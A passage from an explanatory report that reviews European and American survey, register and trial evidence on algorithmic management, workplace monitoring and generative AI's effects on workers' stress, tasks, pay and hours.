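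### How common each practice is

The JRC distinguishes digital monitoring, which collects data about workers, from algorithmic management, which it limits to software that directs or evaluates them. To measure algorithmic management, interviewers asked about supervisors' tasks that automatic systems sometimes perform "with little or no human input".

| Digital monitoring | Share of workers | Algorithmic management | Share of workers |
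|---|---|---|---|
| Hours worked | 37% | Sets shifts or working hours | 24% |
| Entry, exit or movement | 36% | Allocates tasks | 21% |
| Cameras | 14% | Awards points or prizes | 13% |
| Internet use | 14% | Ranks workers against colleagues | 12% |
| Calls or emails | 12% | Gives instructions | 10% |
| Keystrokes, screen or documents | 11% | Can cancel shifts after low ratings | 7% |
| Sensors in the workplace | 4% | Sets the pace | 5% |

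*Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025), the Joint Research Centre's short summary of the survey, calls the two most common practices "lighter forms of monitoring". This seems fair, since an electronic time clock can also protect a worker from unpaid overtime. Cameras are more intrusive, and their use varies widely between countries. About half of workers in Romania said their employer monitors them by camera, compared with 5% in Germany.

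Only about half of workers said their employer had explicitly told them about its monitoring. Workers can't report monitoring they don't know about, so the true rates may be higher than reported.

Algorithmic management is most common among people who use a phone, tablet or wearable device at work but no computer. They reported 1.6 forms of it on average, compared with 0.9 among those who use only an office computer. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues think ordinary employers are adopting the methods of delivery and taxi apps, which also direct people through their phones.

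The survey also fits the evidence from call centres. Software ranks 32% of call-centre workers against their colleagues and sets the pace for 15%, well above the averages of 12% and 5%. But the call-centre figures come from only 69 people, so the 32% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

### AI that workers use themselves

Much of the software in the table follows simple rules and contains no AI. The survey asked separately about AI tools that workers operate themselves, mostly chatbots such as ChatGPT. About 30% of respondents had used one for work in the past year, usually for writing or translation.

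Most of these users said AI made their work easier. The researchers scored each answer +1 for easier, 0 for no difference and −1 for harder. The average was +0.65, meaning the share who said easier exceeded the share who said harder by 65 percentage points. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues also cite a survey of finance and manufacturing workers conducted before ChatGPT's release. About four in five AI users in that survey said AI improved their performance, and three in five said it made their work more enjoyable.

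The most frequent users in AIM-WORK were slightly less positive than occasional ones. People who said AI made their work harder tended to use it for technical tasks such as planning and data analysis. The researchers suspect that employers require some of these tools, whereas workers often choose to use a chatbot. Workers can usually stop using a chatbot they find unhelpful, but a delivery driver has to use the app that assigns the deliveries.

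### Full, physical and informational platformisation

The researchers call the spread of platform companies' methods to ordinary jobs "platformisation". They classify workers by four practices:

- **Physical monitoring** uses cameras, sensors or vehicle trackers.
- **Activity monitoring** covers computer use, calls, emails and online activity.
- **Algorithmic direction** means that software sets shifts, tasks, instructions or pace.
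- **Algorithmic evaluation** means that software ranks workers, rewards them or uses ratings to decide what work they get.

Physical platformisation combines physical monitoring with direction. Lorry drivers are an example, since 60% of them drive a vehicle their employer tracks. Informational platformisation combines activity monitoring with evaluation and is most common in finance and other office work. Workers subject to all four practices are fully platformised.

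The next table compares each class with workers who use digital tools but are not platformised. The researchers adjusted the differences for country, sector, occupation, age, sex, pay, time in the job, union representation, firm size and country of birth. The differences are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely workers' answers vary.

| Class | Share of workers | Stress | Autonomy | Flexible hours |
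|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 2% | +0.18 | −0.30 | −0.17 |
| Physical | 7% | +0.08 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Informational | 9% | No clear difference | No clear difference | −0.10 |
| Partial (milder combinations) | 42% | +0.04 | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| Not platformised | 33% | Comparison group | Comparison group | Comparison group |
| No digital tools | 6% | −0.07 | −0.17 | −0.22 |

These differences are modest. If answers follow a bell curve, the typical fully platformised worker has less autonomy than about 62% of the comparison group and more stress than about 57%, where 50% would mean no difference. All the factors in the analysis together explain only about 4% of the variation in stress. Still, 2% of the EU workforce is three or four million people.

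Fully platformised workers also earn much less than the comparison group, but the gap disappears once the researchers adjust for the type of job and the other factors. Low-paid jobs are therefore more likely to come with this software, but there is no sign that the software itself lowers or raises pay. If wages compensated for bad conditions, as Adam Smith expected, fully platformised workers would earn more than similar workers with less stress and more freedom.

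The result for informational platformisation is good news for many office workers, whose employers may monitor what they do on a computer while letting them decide how to do it. But many call-centre agents probably belong to this class alongside well-paid financial professionals, and an average over both groups could hide serious strain among the agents.

People who use no digital tools (last row of the table) reported less stress than the comparison group, but also less autonomy and less flexible hours. This suggests that software isn't to blame for every bad job.

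The classes have two weaknesses. First, they ignore the monitoring of working hours and of entry and exit, because these are too widespread to distinguish jobs well. Second, the comparison group includes workers subject to one of the four practices. The JRC's summary describes this group, 33% of workers, as having no digital monitoring or algorithmic management, but in the detailed results only 23% of workers have jobs with digital tools and none of the four practices. A comparison with the 23% alone might show somewhat larger differences.

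Self-employed people are less likely than employees to experience most forms of monitoring, but about twice as likely to be fully platformised (4.4%). Some may choose the software to organise their own work, while others may depend on a client or platform that controls them much as an employer would.

### Which countries and which practices

EU-wide averages also hide large differences between countries. Mariscal De Gante Martin, Gonzalez Vazquez and Fernandez Macias (2026), in *Job quality and the platformisation of regular work*, compared countries using AIM-WORK and found that some forms of platformisation were associated with less autonomy and more intense work, but almost only in Central and Eastern Europe. In Western Europe, platformised workers' jobs were generally no better or worse than other workers' jobs. The researchers argue that labour market institutions, such as unions and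 employment law, prevent the harm.

Evidence from Germany partly supports this. Physical platformisation is common in manufacturing but rare in Germany, despite the country's large manufacturing sector. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues cite several case studies in which German works councils, elected bodies that represent a firm's employees, limited how far employers could use software to monitor and direct staff.

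Other possible explanations are that employers in Central and Eastern Europe buy different software, or use it in jobs that were already harder. The number of fully platformised workers in each sample also matters. In many of these countries, 5–10% of workers are fully platformised, but the share is much lower in most of Western Europe. If only 1% of a national sample of 2,500 were fully platformised, the result would depend on 25 people. Chance would typically move their average by 0.2 standard deviations, more than the whole difference in stress across the EU. Researchers can reduce this problem by combining countries, but a neutral result for a single Western country is weak evidence that full platformisation is harmless there.

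The second follow-up paper examines each practice separately instead of grouping them into classes. Mariscal De Gante Martin and Villani (2026), in *Algorithmic management and working conditions in Europe*, found that algorithmic management was generally associated with less autonomy, less freedom to take breaks and more stress. The links were strongest where software directs how people carry out a task or how fast they work. Workers who experienced several practices at once tended to report worse conditions than those who experienced only one.

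The two practices most strongly linked to worse conditions are fairly rare. Software sets the pace for 5% of workers and gives instructions to 10%, while it sets the hours of 24%. A single figure for "workers under algorithmic management" would therefore consist largely of people with automated rosters. It would group Amazon's pickers, whose scanners time them to the second, with nurses who get next month's shifts from an app. The figure could rise sharply without much change in work intensity, or stay the same while employers replaced automated rosters with worse practices.

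### Why monitoring is worse in strained jobs

*Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (October 2026) reports results from Eurofound's 2024 survey of working conditions. In the survey, 19% of EU employees said that a computer program monitors their performance, 18% said that one allocates their tasks, and 10% said that one determines their working hours.

These employees reported higher demands of almost every kind, especially workload, time pressure and emotional demands. They were also more likely to have strained jobs, where demands exceed resources. The link with strain was strongest for automated scheduling and performance monitoring, and weakest for task allocation.

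Eurofound then asked whether a strained job is harder on people when software manages them. The invented scores below, on an exhaustion scale from 0 to 100, show the possible answers.

| Software at work | Job without strain | Job with strain | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| Monitors performance | 33 | 57 | 24 |
| Allocates tasks | 32 | 52 | 20 |
| Sets working hours | 33 | 51 | 18 |

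In this example, monitoring adds 3 points in a job without strain, and strain adds 20 points in a job without software. If these effects added up, a monitored worker in a strained job would score 53. The actual score is 57, so monitoring compounds the strain. Task allocation adds 2 points with or without strain, so it neither compounds nor eases the strain.

Eurofound found that employees with both strain and performance monitoring reported more exhaustion, more conflict between work and family, and less engagement with their work than the separate effects of strain and monitoring would predict. The extra effect was small. Task allocation had no such effect. Automated scheduling seemed to ease the effects of strain slightly, but this result was only marginally significant and may be due to chance.

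Eurofound's survey can't show why monitoring is different, but the warehouse evidence suggests a reason. A worker under strain can often cope by slowing down for ten minutes after a bad hour. If software records those ten minutes and a manager later asks about them, the worker loses that way to recover and has one more thing to worry about. Software that only assigns the next task still lets the worker slow down, and may even save them from deciding what to do first.

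Eurofound and the JRC measured different things, which may explain why their results differ. Eurofound found the worst outcomes with monitoring, while Mariscal De Gante Martin and Villani found the strongest links with software that directs the work. Eurofound asked about software that allocates tasks, which may leave workers free to decide how and how fast to do them. The JRC also asked about software that sets the method and pace. Eurofound's question about monitoring concerned performance, whereas the most common forms of monitoring in AIM-WORK only record hours and attendance. Both sets of results are consistent with software doing the most harm when it controls how fast people work or is used to assess how well they do it.

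### What managers say

*Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), surveyed over 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Japan and the United States about the tools their firms use to manage workers. The managers said which of 15 tools their firm had, and a firm with at least one counted as a user.

| Share of managers whose firm uses... | United States | Four European countries | Japan |
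|---|---|---|---|
| At least one tool | 90% | 79% | 40% |
| Tools that instruct workers | About 90% | 69% | 25% |
| Tools that monitor workers | About 90% | 67% | 32% |
| Tools that evaluate workers | About 90% | 35% | 11% |

American firms also use more of the tools. The OECD's later summary, *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, reports that over three-quarters of US managers said their firm had at least ten of the 15 tools. Most Japanese firms that use any of them use only one. Across the six countries, firms were more likely to use software to reward good performance (23%) than to punish poor performance (14%).

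Managers mostly found the tools useful. About 60% said their decisions had improved because they had more information, could decide faster and had more freedom to decide. The researchers also found that the tools often made managers more satisfied with their jobs. Software can therefore improve managers' jobs even if it reduces workers' autonomy. Workers may also benefit if decisions become more consistent. Managers disagreed about whether the tools reduce bias. Those in the United States commonly thought they did, while those in Europe and Japan were more likely to see no change or an increase.

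These are managers' unverified opinions of their own decisions. But nearly two-thirds of the managers who use the tools had at least one concern about them. The most common were that nobody was clearly accountable for a wrong decision (28%), that managers could not follow the software's logic (27%), and that the software did not adequately protect workers' physical and mental health (27%). If a manager can't follow the logic, a worker who wants to challenge a decision is unlikely to get a good explanation.

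Nearly 90% of managers said their firm had some safeguard, such as guidelines, an audit or a complaints channel. Almost two-thirds of firms consulted workers or their representatives. Workers surveyed by the JRC were less positive, with about half saying their employer had explained its monitoring to them. The surveys covered different countries and asked different questions, and managers may also count a meeting as consultation even if few of their staff attended or remember it.

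### Why the figures range from a tenth to nine tenths

According to Eurofound, software sets the hours of a tenth of European employees. The OECD found algorithmic management in nine-tenths of American firms. European figures alone vary almost as widely, so the gap reflects differences in what researchers count at least as much as differences between Europe and America.

De Micheli, Dente and colleagues (2025) compared several of these figures in *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace*, a study for the European Parliament. The next table adds others, including the 76% from *Computer in command* (2024), a survey of Nordic union members by the Foundation for European Progressive Studies (FEPS) and other think tanks.

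| Who answered | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| EU employees (Eurofound) | Employees whose working hours a program determines | 10% |
| EU firms, in a health and safety survey | Firms that use algorithmic management | 14.5% |
| EU workers (JRC) | Workers whose hours an automatic system sets | 24% |
| EU workers, in Eurofound's survey | Workers affected by any algorithmic management | 42.3% |
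| Europeans, in the EU's Eurobarometer poll | Workers affected by any algorithmic management | 51.3% |
| Nordic union members (FEPS) | Members in sectors such as warehousing and telemarketing with at least one form | 76% |
| Managers in four European countries (OECD) | Firms with at least one of 15 tools | 79% |

An invented economy of 100 firms shows how all these figures could be right. Ten large firms have 500 workers each and use software to set shifts for half their workers. The other 90 firms have ten workers each. None of them uses scheduling software, but 80 have an electronic time clock.

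| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How many firms use scheduling software? | 10 of 100 | 10% |
| How many workers have shifts set by software? | 2,500 of 5,900 | 42% |
| How many workers are at a firm that uses it? | 5,000 of 5,900 | 85% |
| How many firms use it or an electronic time clock? | 90 of 100 | 90% |

The 10% is a share of firms. The 42% includes only workers whose shifts the software sets, while the 85% includes everyone employed at a firm that uses it. The 90% is also a share of firms, but it is based on a broader definition of the software. The OECD's broad definition includes software that merely collects data about workers, and its researchers say this is why their rates are so high.

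The choice of respondents matters as well. Managers know about tools that workers never notice, but may not know how many people each tool affects. The Nordic survey focused on sectors where such software is common, so its 76% does not describe Nordic workers in general. Online platform workers would push a figure higher still. In Eurofound's *Algorithmic control*, a study of such workers, 72% of the younger ones reported surveillance of their communications, six times the JRC's figure for calls and emails among EU employees. (The EU's Platform Work Directive gives platform workers protections that ordinary employees lack.)

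Small differences in wording can also have a large effect. The JRC asked people whether an automatic system allocates their shifts through a digital device, and 24% said yes. Eurofound asked whether a computer program determines their working hours, and 10% said yes. Someone whose manager writes the roster and posts it in an app might well say yes to the first question and no to the second.

The table's figure of 42.3% for workers with at least one practice is hard to reconcile with the rates of 19%, 18% and 10% for the three separate practices, although all of them come from the same Eurofound survey. The three rates add up to 47%, so fewer than 5% of workers could have more than one practice, which is unlikely because these practices tend to occur together. The two studies probably used different cut-offs for counting workers, which would change the result. In its sector chart, *Prevalence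 of algorithmic management in the EU by sector (%)* (2026), Eurofound counted workers who said a program does the task to a large extent or to some extent.

Country rankings also differ between the two surveys. De Micheli and colleagues report that Denmark has the highest rate in Eurofound's survey, at 70%, and Greece the lowest, at 27%. In AIM-WORK, Greece is again near the bottom, but Denmark is close to the EU average for automated shifts and tasks, and Spain and Poland are at the top. A government could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether it has a problem, depending on which of these two good surveys it uses.

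The most useful figure for measuring job quality is the share of workers who experience a specific practice, such as having software set their pace. The share of firms that own the tools for a practice is more useful for predicting where it may spread next.

### What these surveys cannot prove

All three surveys are cross-sectional, meaning they compare different people at one point in time. They can show that people managed by software have more stress, but not that the software caused it.

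The jobs may have been stressful already. An employer is more likely to install trackers in lorries driven through the night than in an office with regular hours, and night driving is tiring with or without a tracker. The JRC's researchers adjusted for occupation, but only in broad groups, one of which contains both drivers and factory machine operators. Differences between jobs in the same group could account for part of the extra stress.

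Management style could also explain some of it. A manager who distrusts staff may buy monitoring software and also shout at people, and neither survey of workers could fully separate the effects of the software from those of the manager's behavior. A worker's state of mind can affect the answers too, because an exhausted person may pay more attention to the software that measures them.

Other problems could make the harm look smaller than it is. Workers who can't stand the monitoring may have left for other jobs before the interviewer called. Those who don't know they are monitored count as unmonitored, which makes the monitored and unmonitored groups look more alike.

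De Micheli and colleagues estimate that the share of EU workers exposed to algorithmic management could rise from 42.3% to 55.5% in the medium term. They predict that without new policy this would slightly increase stress and reduce autonomy, rest and work-life balance. The prediction relies on correlations in Eurofound's 2024 survey, so it holds only if algorithmic management caused the differences seen there and would affect newly exposed workers in the same way.

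A better test would follow the same workers as their employer introduces the software in one site or team after another, as the study of the AI assistant for support agents did. Researchers would need to record stress and autonomy before the first site starts using the software, so employers would have to give them access early.

### An experiment with consultation in Germany

If the effects depend on how employers set up the software, workers and managers might be able to agree on a better version. Milanez (2025), in *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management*, tested this for the OECD in three German manufacturing firms. Workers took part in a laboratory experiment with a simulated algorithmic management system, whose design varied in ways that affected both productivity and job quality.

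Workers, managers and works council representatives then had something concrete to discuss. They agreed on a design that, in their judgement, kept the productivity gains for the firm and improved job quality for the workers. Such a change need not be expensive. For example, software that assigns jobs in a fixed order could instead show a worker the next three and let her choose the order, provided that all three get done on time. She would regain some control over her work, and the firm would still know what everyone was doing.

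Milanez calls for larger studies, in more sectors and countries, to confirm the result. The study covered only three firms, and firms that agree to such an experiment probably get on better with their staff than most. The participants also judged the agreed design in a simulation. A pace that seems comfortable for an afternoon may not be after six months, and a manager may tighten the settings when orders increase.

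German works councils have a legal say over technology that can monitor employees, so managers there have a strong reason to reach agreement. Where workers have no such right, an employer could hold the same discussion and then ignore it. Still, in the three firms in the experiment, the people who would have to work with the software did not ask their employers to give up its benefits, which is encouraging for employers who fear that consultation means doing so.

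## Denmark: new tasks with unchanged pay and hours

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) found that chatbots had given some workers in Denmark new tasks but had no detectable effect on their pay or recorded hours. A survey that questions people only once can't show whether AI has changed their pay, so the economists linked workers' answers to government records of the same people's monthly pay and hours, which start long before ChatGPT.

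### Linking a survey to pay records

The study covers 11 occupations that are highly exposed to AI: teaching, journalism, law, accounting, marketing, software development, financial advice, human resources, clerical work, customer support and IT support. Statistics Denmark invited 115,000 of these workers to complete a survey in late 2023 and again in late 2024. About 25,000 did so each time. Statistics Denmark drew the sample from its own registers, so it could match the answers to pay records up to December 2024.

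Just over a fifth of the people invited replied, and AI enthusiasts might have been more likely to reply. To check for this, the researchers entered people in prize draws worth randomly varied amounts between 1,000 and 10,000 kroner. Larger prizes attracted slightly more people, but chatbot use was about the same in every prize group.

Humlum and Vestergaard then used difference-in-differences, as in the study of the AI assistant for support agents. They compared workers who had used a chatbot for work with others in the same occupation who had not used one and whose employers did not encourage it. They measured how each group changed from before to after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, adjusting for age, sex and experience.

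Users whose employers encouraged chatbots earned about 9% more than the comparison group, and other users earned about 4% more. Pay records show that users already had this advantage before ChatGPT was released, and that it did not grow afterwards. Without those records, the gap could have been mistaken for an effect of AI.

### How precise the result is

The estimates rule out an average effect on earnings of more than 2% in either direction, or 800 kroner a month for someone earning 40,000. Users' answers imply that chatbots saved them about 3% of their working time on average. The study would have detected a 3% rise in pay, but not the 1% rise that would have resulted if employers had passed on only a third of the gain.

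The first version of Humlum and Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) ruled out effects larger than 1%. The claims in the 2026 version are more cautious, though it uses the same two survey rounds.

Earnings did not change detectably, even for people who used chatbots daily or said they saved more than an hour on days they used them. There was also no detectable change in earnings in any single occupation, although those estimates are less precise. Almost 98% of users said chatbots had not affected their earnings. Total hours at workplaces that encouraged chatbots did not change either. However, Bonin and colleagues, whose Danish data run to late 2025, found slower hiring at small firms that adopted AI.

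The one change in the records was that, by December 2024, users were more likely than non-users to have moved into a new occupation, especially IT support. Chatbots may have helped them switch, or people new to a job may find chatbots more useful. Earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for users who switched than for other Danish workers. But people often change jobs for better pay, and the study did not compare these users with non-users who also switched.

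### What changed inside the jobs

Where employers had done nothing to promote chatbots, about 8% of users said using them had led to new kinds of tasks. The share was about 17% where employers encouraged chatbot use, supplied a chatbot or offered training. Training alone was associated with a rise of 8 percentage points, twice as much as encouragement alone. But employers may also train people because they have already assigned them AI-related work.

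The researchers sorted the new AI-related tasks into three groups. About 42% involved producing content, such as prompting a chatbot for marketing copy. Another 35% involved checking AI's output or making sure people used it properly, and roughly a quarter involved fitting AI into the workplace, for example by writing a policy on its use.

Chatbots also changed the work of people who don't use them. One in ten teachers who had never used a chatbot for work reported extra work because of AI, mostly monitoring and responding to their students' use of it. A survey covering only workers' own use would have counted these teachers as unaffected.

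About 85% of users who saved time said they would spend it on other tasks, and 29% on more of the same task. Only 7% chose more breaks and 6% more leisure. People could give several answers. The paper describes this as what workers did with the time, but the survey question was about what they would expect to do if a chatbot saved them time.

The survey asked whether chatbots had increased the worker's workload, and "new types of job tasks" was one way to answer yes. Someone whose new task had replaced an old one might have answered no, so the 8% and 17% figures could be too low.

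The second asked about benefits. One in five users reported higher job satisfaction, with shares ranging from 13% of journalists to 31% of software developers. But the list contained only benefits, so the most negative answer users could give was that they had experienced none, even if they enjoyed their jobs less.

Most workers reported no new tasks, even in occupations where AI should matter most. About 60% of respondents had used a chatbot for work, so the 8% and 17% imply that between 5% and 10% of all workers in these occupations got new tasks through their own use.

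### What unchanged pay can hide

Suppose a legal adviser saves an hour a week on drafting. She might spend it checking contracts that a colleague wrote with AI, or meeting clients, which she enjoys. Her pay records would look the same either way, but her job might have become duller or more interesting.

Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that workers may accept unchanged pay because chatbots make their work easier or more engaging. This applies Rosen's theory of equalising differences to an improvement in working conditions. Alternatively, workers may overestimate how much time they save, or they may be doing more work in the same hours for the same pay. The records can't distinguish between these explanations because they contain no measure of effort or enjoyment.

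The records also depend on what employers report, so they probably miss much of the unpaid work that salaried staff do in the evening. A chatbot could lengthen or shorten someone's real working day without changing their recorded hours.

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, a summary by RFBerlin, which published the paper, advises statistical agencies to track survey and administrative measures together. Administrative records miss changes in tasks, and surveys alone may exaggerate AI's effects because the time people say they save does not always show up in pay or employment.

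### A test across 35 countries

The Danish workers themselves attributed their new tasks to chatbots, and they may have been wrong. In *From Exposure to Adoption*, Henseke (2026) tested for changes in tasks more indirectly, using Eurofound's 2024 survey of working conditions in 35 countries. The survey covers all kinds of jobs, and only 12% of workers used generative AI, ranging from under 3% in Bosnia and Herzegovina to about a quarter in Luxembourg.

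AI users were 10 percentage points more likely than similar non-users to say that technology had created new tasks for them, and 13 points more likely to say it had removed some. But people whose jobs are already changing may be quicker to try AI.

To deal with this, Henseke used a shift-share design, which predicts AI use from two figures that don't depend on an individual worker's choices. The "share" is how exposed the occupation is to AI, and the "shift" is how widely people in the country use AI. Multiplying them gives a prediction for each occupation in each country. The next table shows an invented case in which AI has no effect on tasks.

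| | Country where 20% use AI | Country where 5% use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted AI score, clerks (exposure 0.6) | 12 | 3 |
| Predicted AI score, sales staff (exposure 0.2) | 4 | 1 |
| Gap in predicted AI score | 8 | 2 |
| Clerks who report new tasks | 50% | 40% |
| Sales staff who report new tasks | 35% | 25% |
| Gap in new tasks | 15 points | 15 points |

Clerks must get more new tasks than sales staff for some reason other than AI, such as new office software. New tasks are most common where AI use is highest, but if AI created them, the gap in new tasks between clerks and sales staff should be wider in the first country, where their AI use differs more. The gap is the same in both countries.

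Henseke applied this method to 344 combinations of occupation and country, counting only people who use a computer at work, and found no clear effect of AI on new or removed tasks. The main weakness is that countries where AI spread quickly may also have digitised exposed occupations faster in other ways, for example through remote work. Henseke points out that this would probably make AI's effect look larger than it is.

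The result does little to challenge the Danish findings. Henseke's main estimate implies that for every 100 additional AI users, about 10 more workers would report new tasks, with a margin of error from 22 fewer to 42 more. The Danish figures of 8 and 17 per 100 users are well within that range, as is zero, so the European study is too imprecise to distinguish an effect of that size from no effect.

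### A randomised trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot

A randomised trial avoids the bias that arises when workers choose whether to use AI. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports on one that Microsoft ran with 66 large firms from September 2023 to October 2024. About half of the 7,137 workers got Microsoft 365 Copilot, which adds generative AI to email, documents and video meetings. Microsoft's software recorded how long workers spent on each of these activities.

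| Per week | Average before the trial | Effect of receiving Copilot | Effect of using it in at least half of weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on email | 11.7 hours | 1.3 hours less | 3.6 hours less |
| Email outside working hours | 2.2 hours | 18 minutes less | 50 minutes less |
| Email conversations answered | 13.6 | No clear change | No clear change |
| Time in meetings | 5.2 hours | No clear change | No clear change |
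| Documents completed | 0.8 | No clear change | No clear change |

The last column credits the whole effect to regular users, so it is probably too high if occasional users also saved time.

Spending less of the evening on email improves job quality, but the effect is not universal. Researchers at one technology company found that AI made working days longer and denser. Pay records would probably not show either change.

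The mix of tasks stayed much the same. Dillon and colleagues think this is because people can change how they handle their own email but need their coworkers' agreement to change meetings or how they divide work. The typical participant had only one close coworker with Copilot. A companion report, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), suggests that people may also respond to better meeting summaries by moving more work into meetings, which would offset any time saved.

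This explanation fits the Danish finding that new tasks were most common where employers had invested in AI. An employer can redesign a whole team's work, which one person with a licence for an AI tool usually can't do.

The trial could also have missed changes in the work itself, because the researchers did not see the content of emails or documents. Someone who used to write reports and now corrects AI drafts would still complete the same number of documents. Three of the four researchers work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot, so an independent trial would be useful.

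### Well-being and health in Germany

There is less evidence on health. In *Artificial intelligence and the wellbeing of workers*, Giuntella, König and Stella (2025) compared German workers who were more and less exposed to AI, using surveys that followed people between 2000 and 2020. They found no sizeable harm to well-being or mental health. If anything, workers' health and their satisfaction with it improved, perhaps because exposed jobs became less physically demanding.

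The findings on well-being seem to depend on the method. An earlier version, Giuntella, König and Stella's *Artificial Intelligence and Workers' Well-being* (2023), covered the same years but measured exposure by each worker's first occupation. According to IZA, the labour economics institute that published it, exposed workers had become less satisfied with their jobs and lives. The research is therefore stronger evidence against a large harm to well-being than against a small one.

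*Equal Provision, Unequal Benefit*, a study of more than 8,000 EU employees, found a weak link between AI at work and lower life satisfaction. But it counted automated task allocation and tracking as exposure to AI, so the link may have little to do with chatbots.

### How old the data are

| Study | When the data are from | Technology |
|---|---|---|
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Surveys in late 2023 and late 2024, pay records to December 2024 | Chatbots, mostly ChatGPT |
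| Henseke | Mostly the first half of 2024 | Early generative AI tools |
| Dillon and colleagues | September 2023 to October 2024 | The first release of Microsoft 365 Copilot |
| Giuntella and colleagues | 2000 to 2020 | AI from before ChatGPT |

AI use has grown since then. Henseke cites surveys in which the share of American workers using generative AI for their jobs rose from 26% in late 2024 to 43% in early 2026. Among EU firms with at least ten employees, the share using any AI rose from 13.5% in 2024 to 20% in 2025.

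The tools have changed even more. In 2024 most people typed a request into a chatbot and decided what to do with the reply. Today's AI agents could remove more tasks, require more checking, or begin to affect pay, so the null results from 2024 are weak evidence about work in late 2026.

Denmark could repeat its study with newer tools, because its pay records update continuously and researchers can analyse them years later. But researchers can't go back and ask people how demanding their work was before they began using agents, so a statistical office that wants that comparison needs to ask workers now.

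## A technology company where AI tools made work more intense

Researchers who observe people at work can sometimes see them doing more in the same hours, which pay records can't show. Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, studied a US technology company of about 200 people from April to December 2025. They reported in *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* (*Harvard Business Review*, 2026) that staff who used generative AI worked faster, took on more kinds of tasks and worked during more hours of the day, often without anyone asking them to.

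The researchers observed staff in person two days a week, followed the company's internal messages and held more than 40 long interviews with people in engineering, product, design, research and operations. The company paid for AI subscriptions but did not require anyone to use them. Ye told Counts, in an interview for the university, that she and her fellow researcher did not start with a theory about whether AI adds to work or reduces it.

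### Three ways the work grew

Employees began doing a wider range of tasks. Product managers and designers wrote code, and researchers took on engineering. Some of this work might once have justified hiring another person. Engineers then had to correct and finish code from colleagues who were "vibe-coding" (describing a program to an AI and largely relying on what it writes). They gave much of this help in chat threads or at someone's desk, outside formal code review.

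Work also spread into breaks and evenings. People sent prompts during lunch, in meetings or while a file loaded, and some sent a last one before leaving their desk so that the AI could work while they were away. Typing a line to a chatbot felt more like chatting than working. Some noticed only later that their breaks no longer refreshed them.

Finally, people worked on more things at once. They wrote code by hand while an AI wrote another version, or ran several AI agents in parallel, and kept switching between them to check the results. The programmer Willison (2026) recognises this from his own work. He often runs two or three projects side by side, and after an hour or two his mental energy for the day is almost gone.

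### From faster tasks to higher expectations

Ranganathan and Ye describe a cycle in which AI speeds up some tasks, so people come to expect faster work. To keep up, workers rely on AI more, which lets them attempt a wider range of work, and their days fill up again. This can happen without managers raising any targets, because everyone can see how much their colleagues now get done. One engineer said, "You just work the same amount or even more."

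A hypothetical example shows why the extra work is hard to undo. A product manager has 20 tasks a week that take two hours each, for a total of 40 hours. AI cuts each task to an hour and a half, which saves her ten hours. She spends eight of them writing four small pieces of code, which she enjoys, and goes home two hours earlier. A few months later, her colleagues rely on the code. One week, AI can't help with half of her usual tasks. Including the coding, she needs 43 hours that week, three more than before she had the tool.

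An engineer also has to check her code. If she and four colleagues each write four pieces of code a week, and he spends half an hour checking each one, that adds ten hours to his week. He did not choose this work, and a survey about AI that covered only the product managers would miss it.

The staff chose to take on the extra work, many found it rewarding, and they depended less on others, so there is a case for welcoming the change. Because control rose along with demands, these may have been what Karasek calls active jobs rather than high-strain ones. But workers lose some of that control as the extra effort becomes the normal standard. Ye told Counts that people described momentum in individual moments with AI, but sometimes said they felt busier and more stretched when they looked back on their work as a whole.

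### What one company can show

The study is good evidence of how AI can make work more intense. Few surveys would have recorded a prompt sent over lunch, because the sender hardly thought of it as work.

The study is weak evidence of how often AI makes work more intense, or by how much. The researchers studied one company, in an industry full of AI enthusiasts, and had no comparison group, so they can't rule out that the company would have become busier in 2025 anyway. They seem to have relied mainly on people's memories of what work was like before AI. They call the research "in-progress", and their article gives no figures for hours, stress or burnout. It describes burnout as a possible result of the growing workload.

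Precise burnout figures circulate online as if they came from this study. *Berkeley Study Finds AI Increases Employee Workload Instead of Reducing It* (ypyl, 2026) lists among the study's findings that 83% of employees said AI had increased their workload, and that 62% of mid-level staff, 61% of entry-level staff and 38% of managers reported burnout. According to tianpan.co's *UC Berkeley Study*, the company's staff had reached almost the same burnout rates "by month six".

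The numbers match those from a different survey, in DHR Global's *Workforce Trends Report 2026*. In that survey, 62% of associates, 61% of entry-level employees and 38% of top executives said that burnout made them less engaged at work. IndustryWeek's *DHR Global* reports that the recruitment firm surveyed 1,500 white-collar workers in North America, Europe and Asia, and that 83% had some degree of burnout. None of these figures is about AI. The 38% for top executives should have raised suspicion, because a company of 200 people has only a handful of them.

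### American time diaries

Larger studies can test whether people in jobs exposed to AI work longer. Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *AI and the Extended Workday*, used the American Time Use Survey, in which people report what they did the previous day in 15-minute steps. They left out the technology sector and compared 2022 with 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. Weekly working time rose by 3.75 hours more, and leisure fell by 3.85 hours more, in an occupation at the 75th percentile of exposure to generative AI than in one at the 25th.

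An effect that large is hard to attribute to ChatGPT alone. If the share of workers using it in 2023 was 25 percentage points higher in the more exposed occupation, each additional user would have to work 15 extra hours a week to produce a gap of 3.75 hours, unless AI also lengthened the workdays of people who didn't use it. The estimate is also noisy because the survey samples different people each year and covers a single day for each. Two years of data can't show whether hours in exposed occupations were already growing faster.

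Jiang and colleagues also studied 124,385 people over the whole period from 2004 to 2023, measuring exposure by how closely job descriptions match AI patents. The gap in working time was 2.25 hours a week across occupations, but it fell to 1.15 hours when they compared each occupation with itself over time. The second comparison is the better test because some exposed occupations, such as management, have long hours for other reasons. Most of those years came before generative AI, and the diaries do not record whether anyone used AI.

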